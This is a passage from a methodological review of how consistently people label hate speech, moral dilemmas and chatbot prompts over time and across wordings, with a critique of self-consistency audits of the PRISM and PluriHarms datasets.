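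The majority vote was much steadier than individual labels, but it still changed on more than one comment in nine, which is a lot for a vote of 22 people. If everyone had leaned the same way on each comment, with an 85% chance of giving the usual label, individuals would have repeated their own labels 74.5% of the time and the majority would almost never have changed. The changes must have come mainly from comments that split the group nearly evenly. Most moral datasets have only three to five labels per item, so their majority votes are probably less steady than this one.

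Two annotators gave the same comment different labels 35.8% of the time, and a single annotator gave it different labels on two occasions 25.5% of the time. If each person has a fixed chance of calling a given comment hateful, about 70% of the disagreement between people comes from individual inconsistency and would remain even if they all had the same leanings. For the kidney comparison that split people 53% to 47%, inconsistency accounted for less than 40% of the disagreement.

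Some researchers now publish every annotator's label instead of only the majority label, to preserve minority views. This is a good idea, but if each annotator labels a text only once, readers could easily mistake an annotator's wavering for a minority view.

Two native English speakers had labelled these comments for the original dataset with almost perfect agreement, but the bilingual group's majority vote matched their labels only 71.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the years between the studies, or from the newer annotators being Germans judging American arguments.

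### Two hundred difficult items

For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues had annotators label 50 items from each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective (sentiment), whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). Of the 30 Americans who started, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

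| Task | Possible labels | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The researchers call the overall figure remarkably similar to the earlier 74.5%, but the similarity may be partly coincidental. The bilingual annotators labelled nearly all of an existing test set, while the Americans saw only items on which previous annotators had disagreed strongly. People tend to contradict themselves more on such items, so an ordinary sample of offensive comments would probably have given a higher figure. Dropout could have raised the figure, if the 14 people who left were less consistent than those who stayed.

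Because there are so few items, the offence figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, judging by how much the items varied. The choice of hard items is a bigger limitation, because adding more of them would make the figure more precise without making it representative. The researchers also accept that inattention may explain some of the changed answers.

The researchers had expected labels to be more stable on offence and sentiment, which people usually consider subjective, than on the two linguistic tasks. Instead, labels were most stable on offence and anaphora. These are also the only tasks with two possible labels rather than three, which makes it easier to match an earlier answer by chance. The ranking may therefore be a poor measure of how subjective each task is.

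The 16 annotators differed little in consistency, so there was little basis for filtering out the less consistent ones. Individual scores ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If everyone had been equally consistent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points over 200 items. In the bilingual study the standard deviation was 15.7 points, far more than chance would produce, so some of those annotators really were less consistent than others. Removing them might have helped, but the researchers excluded only people who failed attention checks and published the full set of labels.

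### How long to wait before asking again

Neither study could draw on much earlier practice. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement. Most of those that gave enough detail repeated items within a single session, and none treated inconsistency as possible information about the items. The search may have missed papers that call the check something else, and practice may have changed since then.

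The only paper on abusive language among the 56 reported a kappa of 0.89. Its annotators were experts who worked under closer supervision than the bilingual crowdworkers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) mentions no earlier hate speech project with self-consistency checks. It argues that these checks are particularly valuable for subjective tasks, where each annotator should still label consistently even though different annotators may well disagree.

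The evidence on timing comes from tasks with little moral content. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) had annotators link Chinese words to their English translations. The annotators' agreement with their own earlier work was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month, so the share of mismatches roughly tripled between one week and one month.

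Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people to rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. They asked for a second rating of 180 of these a few minutes to a few days later. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average, and differences were more common when more time had passed between the two.

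Abercrombie and colleagues cite these two studies to support waiting two weeks. Both show that people look too consistent when they repeat a task immediately, but neither shows that agreement levels off after two weeks. In the word-linking task, agreement was still falling at one month. The bilingual study offers better support, because people who returned later, up to eight weeks after the first session, were no less consistent than those who returned after two. However, few people returned late, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their consistency.

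Annotators who know the categories well may still label inconsistently after a long wait. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who, on three occasions separated by five weeks to ten months, divided the same three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function. The expert had invented the labelling scheme, yet kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The divisions between segments were more consistent, at 0.47 to 0.73. This evidence comes from one person doing an unusual task.

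Two weeks is a sensible default interval for repeating moral labels. Most people will have forgotten how they labelled an ordinary comment by then. The dilemma and questionnaire studies also suggest that people's moral answers change only slightly more over years than over days, so the main effect of a much longer wait would be that more participants drop out.

### Unclear comments and contested ones

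Many dataset builders want to remove ambiguous items while keeping those on which people hold different views. Agreement between annotators can't separate the two, because it is low for both. Abercrombie and colleagues propose also measuring how consistently each annotator labels the same item over time. This gives four combinations of high and low agreement, which they call the reliability-stability matrix.

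| Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Proposed interpretation | Share of offence items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Straightforward | 38% | 40% |
| Low | High | Subjective: people hold different views | 18% | 14.5% |
| Low | Low | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled | 30% | 36.5% |
| High | Low | Systematic errors or a change in values | 14% | 9% |

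The researchers reason that people with a settled view will repeat it, while people who can't tell what a comment means will answer differently the second time. The last combination should be rare. If people's leanings stay fixed, they can't on average agree with others more than with themselves, so something would have to change many people's answers at once. The researchers give the #MeToo movement as a possible example.

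To test the matrix, two postdoctoral researchers read the items that had produced disagreement or inconsistency and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix works, items they called subjective should show higher self-agreement than those they called ambiguous. Neither kind of agreement differed significantly between their categories (p = 0.26).

This result doesn't refute the matrix, because the experts' initial labels agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.26 for offence and 0.02 for anaphora. The experts resolved their differences in discussion with a third researcher, but labels with so little initial agreement are a poor standard for testing anything else.

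The self-agreement scores were also too imprecise for a fair test. Each item's score came from just 16 people, who either repeated their earlier label or didn't. With so few people, chance would produce about half of the variation in scores between offence items, so many items could have ended up in the wrong row of the table. A fair test would need far more annotators per item.

More annotators would not solve every problem with the matrix. Suppose someone writes "These people never learn" under an article about a protest. One annotator always takes "these people" to mean the police, and another always takes it to mean the protesters' ethnic group. Each is consistent but they disagree with each other, so the matrix would classify the comment as subjective, even though they may have identical views about what is hateful. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) would call this impossibility,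 meaning that the item lacks the information needed to label it. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, where the instructions are at fault, and from subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's values.

The opposite mistake is also possible. People may understand a comment perfectly but waver over its label because they find it borderline. The matrix would then classify the comment as ambiguous, although a dataset about moral disagreement ought to include it.

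A filter based on the matrix would delete the 30% of offence items that have low agreement of both kinds and keep the 18% classed as subjective. A dataset builder could defend this as removing items with unsteady labels. But there is no evidence yet that it would remove unclear comments while keeping contested ones, so it shouldn't be described that way.

Asking annotators to explain their labels looks more promising. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 entailment items and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators saw everyone's explanations, without names, and judged whether each one made sense. They still accepted 89% of their own explanations. The items had started with 878 labels, counting each label once per item. Of these, 129 lost the support of everyone who had chosen them, and the researchers counted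 those as errors. Removing explanations that their writers no longer accepted raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

With the protest comment, this method would reveal the two readings of "these people". Its weakness is that annotators see other people's arguments before making their own judgments. Some may change their minds because of those arguments, so the result isn't an independent repeat.

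*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that can make the second session unnecessary. It estimates each annotator's competence while preserving systematic differences between groups of annotators. This helps only if annotators' views vary by the groups used in the model. Countries and regions would be poor choices for offensive language, since they explained less than 4% of the variance in Davani and colleagues' ratings.

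### When the second label is better

A label may change because the annotator has learned, but all these methods treat the change as a sign that something was wrong with the item or the annotator. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people each labelled 30 dialogues for techniques of social influence such as flattery. They then spent two weeks labelling about 174 others before labelling the original 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their technique labels.

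Annotators often replaced the vague category "Liking" with the more specific "Labeling". They also described the consequences of manipulation in more detail and became more confident. Psychologists and communication experts improved most clearly, although they changed fewer of their labels than the parents, teachers and teenagers did. The reversal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether annotators learned.

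The researchers also tested which labels were more useful to an AI model. With 30 of the earlier annotations as examples, a model scored 0.521 for overlap with the annotators' labels on the main set of dialogues. With 30 of the later ones, it scored 0.536. The gain is small, and a calibration session might explain it. The researchers held the session after the first round to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. The main labels and the later labels both came after it, so they might resemble each other more closely even if the later labels were no more accurate.

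Learning is a less likely explanation for the changes in the hate speech study, because its annotators spent under half an hour on each session and had no training in between. Anyone with the published labels could still look for signs of learning by checking whether most annotators' changes went in the same direction. For example, if annotators had become more sensitive to veiled insults, more comments should have moved from "not hateful" to "hateful" than the other way. Random changes would go in each direction roughly equally often if the two labels were about equally common in each session.

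If the labels changed in a shared direction, that would be a reason not to delete them automatically. It wouldn't prove that the later labels were better, because a news story between the sessions could also shift labels in one direction. A team could ask the annotators to explain a sample of the changes, and keep the second label where they describe something they had missed the first time.

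## The same moral case in other words and another order

The hate speech annotators contradicted themselves no more often when a comment was shown again in another language than in the same one. But translators try to preserve the original emphasis, which psychologists who study framing change on purpose. These psychologists describe the same moral case in two ways, or place it before or after another case, and compare the verdicts. Their experiments show what a paraphrase or order check could catch in a moral dataset.

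### Killing one or saving five

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read a "kill" wording and half a "save" wording, with identical outcomes. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reproduces the options for a runaway trolley, crediting them to a 1993 paper by Petrinovich with samples of 361 and 60 people. In shortened form, they were:

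| Wording | Throw the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | The one person on the side track dies | The five people die |
| Save | The five people on the main track live | The one person lives |

The wording strongly affected people's answers, and more agreed to act in the "save" version. Each option mentions only one of its two results, so readers have to work out the other. An annotator who doesn't do this will judge the switch by a death in one version and by five survivors in the other.

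Order had a less consistent effect, changing the answers in one series of dilemmas but making no major difference in two others. Wording doesn't always matter either. In *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a study of 1,040 people judging the classic trolley dilemma, choices did not differ significantly between framings.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. In experiments where different groups read each version, the groups' judgments differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that is roughly 20 percentage points.

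The true effect is probably smaller. Many published results only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing studies to balance the distribution of results, the effect fell to 0.22, or roughly 10 points on an evenly split question. That estimate is also uncertain, because it assumes that missing studies caused the imbalance.

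About 85% of the results in the comparison came from a single puzzle or close variants of it. In the original, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. With this wording, 72% of people chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. A rough calculation from the published averages gives an effect of about 0.3 for all other scenarios, without correcting for missing studies. Few items in moral datasets resemble the disease puzzle, so 0.50 is a poor guide to how much their labels depend on wording.

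### Philosophers and the trolley they saw first

Most framing studies test people with no training in ethics. Some philosophers reply that experts would do better, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this defence on 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities.

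*A response to critiques* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) discusses one pair of cases in which a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by shoving a person in front of it. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 73% rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. The two groups of non-philosophers showed order effects of similar size.

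The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that the gap widened to 70% against 28% when the order of a second pair of cases worked in the same direction.

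A second experiment reproduced the effect on verdicts but not the effect on principles. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

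| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of Switch moved from slightly good to slightly bad, while ratings of Push hardly changed. An order check would therefore be most useful on items like Switch, which people judge more harshly after a worse case.

Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the other participants but showed order effects just as large.

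About 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem, and they were no less affected than the others. If this holds for annotators, asking them whether their view is settled can't replace asking them about the case a second time. The result calls for caution because the subgroups were fairly small and because professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable, as the philosopher Regina Rini points out in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post.

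An order effect can also come from learning. *A response to critiques* discusses objections from Horne and Livengood, who note that most of these studies record each verdict before presenting the next case, so the first case may teach people something relevant to the second. Schwitzgebel thinks this is unlikely for experts judging familiar cases. It is much more plausible for ordinary annotators who have never compared pushing someone with flipping a switch.

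### Whose verdict would flip?

These experiments mostly compare groups. The 2015 study also used versions of the disease puzzle. When the first version they read gave the number of people who would "die", 79% of philosophers chose the risky option, compared with only 32% when it gave the number who would "be saved". The wording clearly had an effect, but we can't tell from these percentages how many of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

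The two percentages set only limits. If a share *a* chooses an option under one wording and a share *b* chooses it under the other, the share of people whose answer depends on the wording is

at least |a − b|, and at most the smaller of (a + b) and (2 − a − b)

The share of philosophers whose answer depends on the wording is between 47% and 89%. It is 47% if the wording pushed everyone it affected in the same direction, and 89% if it pushed as many people as possible in the opposite direction. If two groups both split 50–50, comparing them would show no effect, even though anywhere from none to all of the people might change their answers with the wording.

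To identify which people change their answers between wordings, a stability filter needs answers to both wordings from the same person, which psychologists call a within-subject design. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups alone cannot show how widespread framing effects are. They tested four types of framing effect within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

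Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues pooled had shown both versions of a case to the same people. The average effect in those 19 was 0.67, which isn't comparable with the 0.50 from separate groups because it is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes rather than the spread of people's answers.

### Two wordings in two orders

If one person sees both wordings, the answer to the first may influence the answer to the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave each participant a "save" version of one story and a "die" version of another, in random order. Answers to the same wording were always closer to an even split when it came second than when it came first. Perhaps some people noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent.

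The remedy is to vary which wording comes first. Suppose 200 annotators judge the gas dilemma twice, a week apart, and half read the "kill" wording first while the other half read the "save" wording first. In this invented example, 40 of every 100 always say yes to pushing the switch and 30 always say no. The remaining 30 initially say yes if they read "save" and no if they read "kill", but a week later ten of them remember their first answer and repeat it.

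| Group | First week | Yes | Second week | Yes | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 people) | Kill | 40% | Save | 60% | 20% |
| B (100 people) | Save | 70% | Kill | 50% | 20% |

With group A alone, a researcher could not tell whether people said yes more often because of the new wording or because a week had passed. Group B settles it. The wording effect is the average gain from "kill" to "save", and the effect of time is the average gain from the first week to the second:

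wording effect = ½ [(60 − 40) + (70 − 50)] = 20 points

effect of time = ½ [(60 − 40) + (50 − 70)] = 0 points

Most dataset builders would have stopped after the first week. They would have published a majority for no if they had used only the "kill" wording, and a majority for yes if they had used only "save". Counterbalancing the wordings gives 55% yes, which doesn't depend on which wording the builder prefers. But 30 of every 100 labels would still have been the opposite under the other wording, and the published data would not show which ones.

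A stability filter uses the second week's answers to find people whose answers depend on the wording. Dropping everyone who changed their answer leaves 80 people in each group, and 56% of those who remain say yes. The average barely changes, but the labels are better because the share that depends on the wording falls from 30% to 12.5%. The filter still misses ten people in each group whose first answer depended on the wording but who gave the same answer in the second week.

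The example doesn't account for people who change their answers even when the wording stays the same. To measure how often this happens, the builder needs two more groups, one that reads "kill" both times and one that reads "save" both times. If 14% of those people changed their answers, as in the dilemma study, most of the 20% who changed in groups A and B might have done so without any rewording. If rewording acts independently of this tendency, it would reverse the answers of only about 8% of people.

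The same layout works for other order checks, with the two wordings replaced by "yes above no" and "no above yes", or by "after Push" and "before Push".

### When a new wording asks a new question

A paraphrase check is unfair to annotators if the new wording changes something morally relevant, and people disagree about when that happens. In one trolley experiment, 90% of people said it was permissible for "John" to sacrifice one person for five, but only 65% said so when the agent was "you". Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, doubts that this is only a framing effect, because readers know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, and almost nothing about John's. Sinnott-Armstrong considers the change morally irrelevant.

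Changing the word for the verdict causes a similar problem. O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had people judge 15 stories using one of four words: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They applied "wrong" and "inappropriate" slightly more readily than the other two. This difference may be justified, since someone can act wrongly in ignorance and deserve no blame. The title of another study, *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, also describes a consistent opinion.

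Even the disease puzzle is open to dispute. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected second answers as much as first answers, and that experts familiar with the puzzle should have known that the numbers were exact. The reply about experts is stronger, since second answers could have drifted towards an even split simply because people wanted to match their first answers.

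To ensure that two versions of a case were equivalent, McDonald and colleagues required both to have the same expected outcome and had two researchers agree on every study they included. This catches changes in the facts, but it can miss changes in how readers understand them. To detect those, a dataset builder can ask a separate group how many people will die under each option, how likely that is, and what they assume about the characters. If the answers differ between versions, the builder should revise the paraphrase before using it to judge annotators.

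Another test is to reword a statement to rule out a suspected misreading and see whether the answers change. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, did this with a statement from an earlier experiment by James Andow, that the death of an innocent bystander "counts against" pushing him. In that experiment 72% agreed, which seems remarkably low. Dabbagh suspected that some people had taken the statement to mean that pushing him was wrong overall. Much of the apparent moral disagreement was a misunderstanding, because agreement rose to about 90% with wording designed to block that reading. Roughly the same share could say who is shortest if Peter is taller than Alex and Alex is taller than Max.

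The result of such a test can be ambiguous. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* cites research outside ethics in which framing effects disappeared once the problems were described more fully. Readers may have filled gaps in the short versions differently, in which case the versions were never equivalent. But a description that gives both how many live and how many die also presents the two framings together, which could cancel a real bias.

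What counts as morally relevant is itself a moral question, so no test can settle it. Someone who cares only about outcomes may regard "kill one" and "let one die" as the same case, while many others see a crucial difference. A dataset builder who treats the two as paraphrases is making a moral judgment, and the filter will tend to remove annotators who disagree with it.

### How much damage framing does

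Philosophers have argued over these experiments because they bear on moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable in many circumstances. He says that we ought to know this and so shouldn't trust them without independent support. He sets no exact limit on the acceptable chance of error but suggests that 45% is clearly too high.

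Demaree-Cotton replies that the size of the effect matters, and tries to calculate it from published studies. In one, a man lies to a buyer about a defective car. 88% of people thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger when the stranger version came first, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. She takes the 22-point difference to mean that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78% would not. Across all the significant effects she found, an average of 80% of people would not change their answer by her estimate, which she is inclined to think is good enough for initial trust.

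McDonald and colleagues correctly object that a difference between groups does not give the chance that a particular person's verdict depends on the frame. By the limits given earlier, 22% to 46% of people could have changed their answer about Nick, so at most 78% would have kept it. But counting every change as an error overstates the number of wrong answers, which partly offsets this. As with reversals between sessions, only one of the two answers need be wrong, so if 22% of people would change, the order makes about 11% of answers wrong.

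Demaree-Cotton's figures may also exaggerate the problem for everyday morality, because most come from strange and difficult dilemmas. The lowest, 60% to 68%, come mainly from *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012), where only 25 people saw each order. She expects framing to matter less where people have firm views. Rewording is unlikely to make many people approve of torturing a child, for example.

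Her figures, however, cover one influence at a time. A real verdict may depend on the wording, the previous item and the order of the answers at once, and she acknowledges that nobody had studied how such effects combine. Schwitzgebel adds that philosophical arguments often link several judgments. Three independent judgments that are each 80% reliable would all be right only 51% of the time.

Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can change how strongly people hold their moral verdicts even if the verdicts themselves are fairly stable. A dataset builder who publishes ratings rather than yes-or-no labels therefore needs to decide how large a shift in ratings counts as failing the stability check.

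In Andow's later experiments, as Dabbagh describes them, framing had little or no effect on whether people thought a particular fact counted for or against an act. General rules of thumb, like those in Social Chemistry, may therefore be less sensitive to rewording than verdicts on hard cases, though nobody seems to have tested this on the rules themselves.

### Showing people both versions

A dataset builder could let annotators reconsider inconsistent answers instead of deleting them. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study, tested this with five pairs of morally equivalent cases. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated every case on a six-point scale, then rated them all again in one of three ways. The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences between each person's paired ratings and ranges from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 25.

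| How people saw the cases the second time | Score in first round | Score in second round | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 38% |
| Together on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 52% |
| Together, after a prompt about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 51% |

In the first round, people gave different ratings to 62% of the pairs. The inconsistency was milder than that figure suggests, because even a one-point gap counted, and the average gap within those pairs was about 1.7 points. Seeing the cases together reduced the gaps more than seeing them separately.

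The prompt showed people their own earlier ratings and asked whether they were consistent. It may have helped a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Some people admitted they had been inconsistent but didn't change their answers, while others corrected theirs without admitting the inconsistency.

Showing people both cases together and having them rate the cases again is a promising alternative to a strict filter. Among people who saw the cases together, about 60% of pairs were inconsistent at first, and just over half of those ended up with matching ratings. A dataset builder who filtered after the second round would delete far fewer labels. However, putting two cases side by side suggests that their ratings should match, so some people may have aligned their ratings without thinking about either case.

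Showing two cases together can reverse a moral comparison. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who rated cases separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. People who saw the two cases together thought the opposite, probably because the numbers of lives saved were easier to compare. The reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks. Nobody has shown that the joint answers are better, so a dataset builder who lets annotators reconsider should publish their separate answers too.

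## Near-identical prompts in the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings

Researchers usually can't repeat items for annotators once a dataset is finished, but they can search it for pairs of similar items that the same annotator happened to rate and compare the two ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets of people's reactions to chatbots, both of which have no reported planned repeats.

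For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. The instructions steered many conversations towards participants' values and controversies such as abortion. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

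In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help trafficking children.

### How the search works

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is cosine similarity:

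similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM. PluriHarms has no pairs that close, so they lowered the requirement to 0.70. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
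| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between the two ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

They conclude that typical annotators, and not just a few unreliable ones, often rate similar prompts inconsistently.

The two PRISM percentages are hard to reconcile, since only 20% of pairs were inconsistent but the median annotator was inconsistent on more than half. An appendix to the paper reports 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same 0.90 threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The median of 56.4% almost certainly comes from this much larger set. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain why the two sets differ.

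### Different answers to the same prompt

In at least 26,582 of the 43,933 pairs, the two prompts were identical. People held only five or six conversations each, so they can't have typed the same prompt that often. PRISM's design produces such pairs automatically, because four answers to one opening prompt make six pairs that share that prompt. Its 8,011 conversations therefore make up to 48,066 such pairs.

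If the pairs arose this way, most of the median annotator's "conflicts" are cases of liking one answer at least 15 points more than another. Kirk and colleagues gave people sliders to record such differences, so the 56.4% would not be evidence of inconsistency.

The smaller set has the same problem to a lesser degree. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers and are real contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 683 pairs had identical answers, so the exact rate of contradiction among such pairs is unknown. Because the other 71 inconsistent pairs had different answers, at most 612 pairs had identical ones, and the rate is at least 65 in 612, or 11%.

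The researchers examined the 44 contradictions in which the model was also the same. In one, an annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to inattention or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view. This sorting depended heavily on the topic of the exchange. The researchers counted a large gap on a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't imagine a real preference about it, so it means little that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges fell into that category. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content.

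Participants probably saw some of these answers side by side, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat the ratings as coming from different occasions. At later turns, PRISM participants saw two answers from one model, and two answers to a short message could easily be identical. In one published case, a participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" and gave the same reply about investment tips ratings of 100 and 50. They are unlikely to have had that exact exchange in two separate conversations.

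Four of the nine PRISM cases printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have rated one of two identical answers and left the other at 50, even though they had a clear opinion of the answer.

### Similar prompts that were meant to differ

PluriHarms annotators rated only the prompts, so differences between answers can't explain why they rated near-identical prompts differently. But all 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent and one prompt worse in each of the other four.

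| Subject of the two prompts | Judgment of the pair | Average ratings | Clearly inconsistent annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equivalent | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | Equivalent | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Equivalent | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Gaining a child's trust online | First is worse | 86 and 80 | 3% |
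| Pupils' records at a named school | Second is worse | 28 and 51 | 7% |
| Children tormenting a cat | Second is worse | 68 and 74 | 10% |
| Objects people use for self-injury | Second is worse | 63 and 68 | 11% |

The last column uses a stricter rule than the 15-point gap. For equivalent prompts, it counts gaps of more than 30 points. For the others, it counts people who rated the worse prompt more than 15 points lower. By this rule, 78 of the 673 comparisons (12%) were inconsistent.

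The 36% in the earlier table includes every gap of 15 points or more, in either direction. In 106 of these 240 "inconsistencies", or nearly half, the annotator rated the worse prompt clearly higher, as the researchers thought they should.

PluriHarms contains such pairs by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. The two prompts about the school are very probably versions of one original. A similarity search will tend to find pairs like these first, and it would also match the two Jenny endings in ETHICS.

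Embedding similarity is also only a rough guide to meaning. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people how similar 90 pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning. These ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. The study used a different embedding model and much longer texts, so the search may work better on short prompts. Even so, at least one person, and preferably more, needs to read the pairs before counting any gaps. A single researcher judged the seven pairs here.

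### What the equivalent pairs show

The three equivalent pairs are the best evidence in the PluriHarms audit. In these pairs, 29% of the rating gaps exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One annotator rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

Imprecise slider placement could explain many of the smaller gaps. Suppose someone has a firm opinion, but their slider placements vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two placements then has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. About 29% of the differences would be larger than 15 points, but only 3% would be larger than 30, so imprecision alone does not explain the larger gaps.

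Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these differences to preferences that people form from the wording. This fits the reactor prompts, where the average fell by 15 points. The first prompt mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like an engineer's goal. The explanation fits the app prompts less well. For those, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points but the average hardly moved, so the changes must have roughly cancelled out. Wavering or carelessness could produce this pattern, but so could wordings that affect different people in opposite ways. Exact repeats would help to distinguish these explanations.

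Annotators may also use the scale differently as they go along. After several appalling prompts, an annotator might rate a middling one 40 instead of 60, even if they would still rank the prompts in the same order. Those ratings would count as inconsistent in the audit, but the difference would matter little to a developer who uses only the rankings.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what filtering would do to PluriHarms. They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This experiment used a different measure, which requires no repeated or equivalent prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and the researchers calculated for each annotator and theme:

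inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of their ratings

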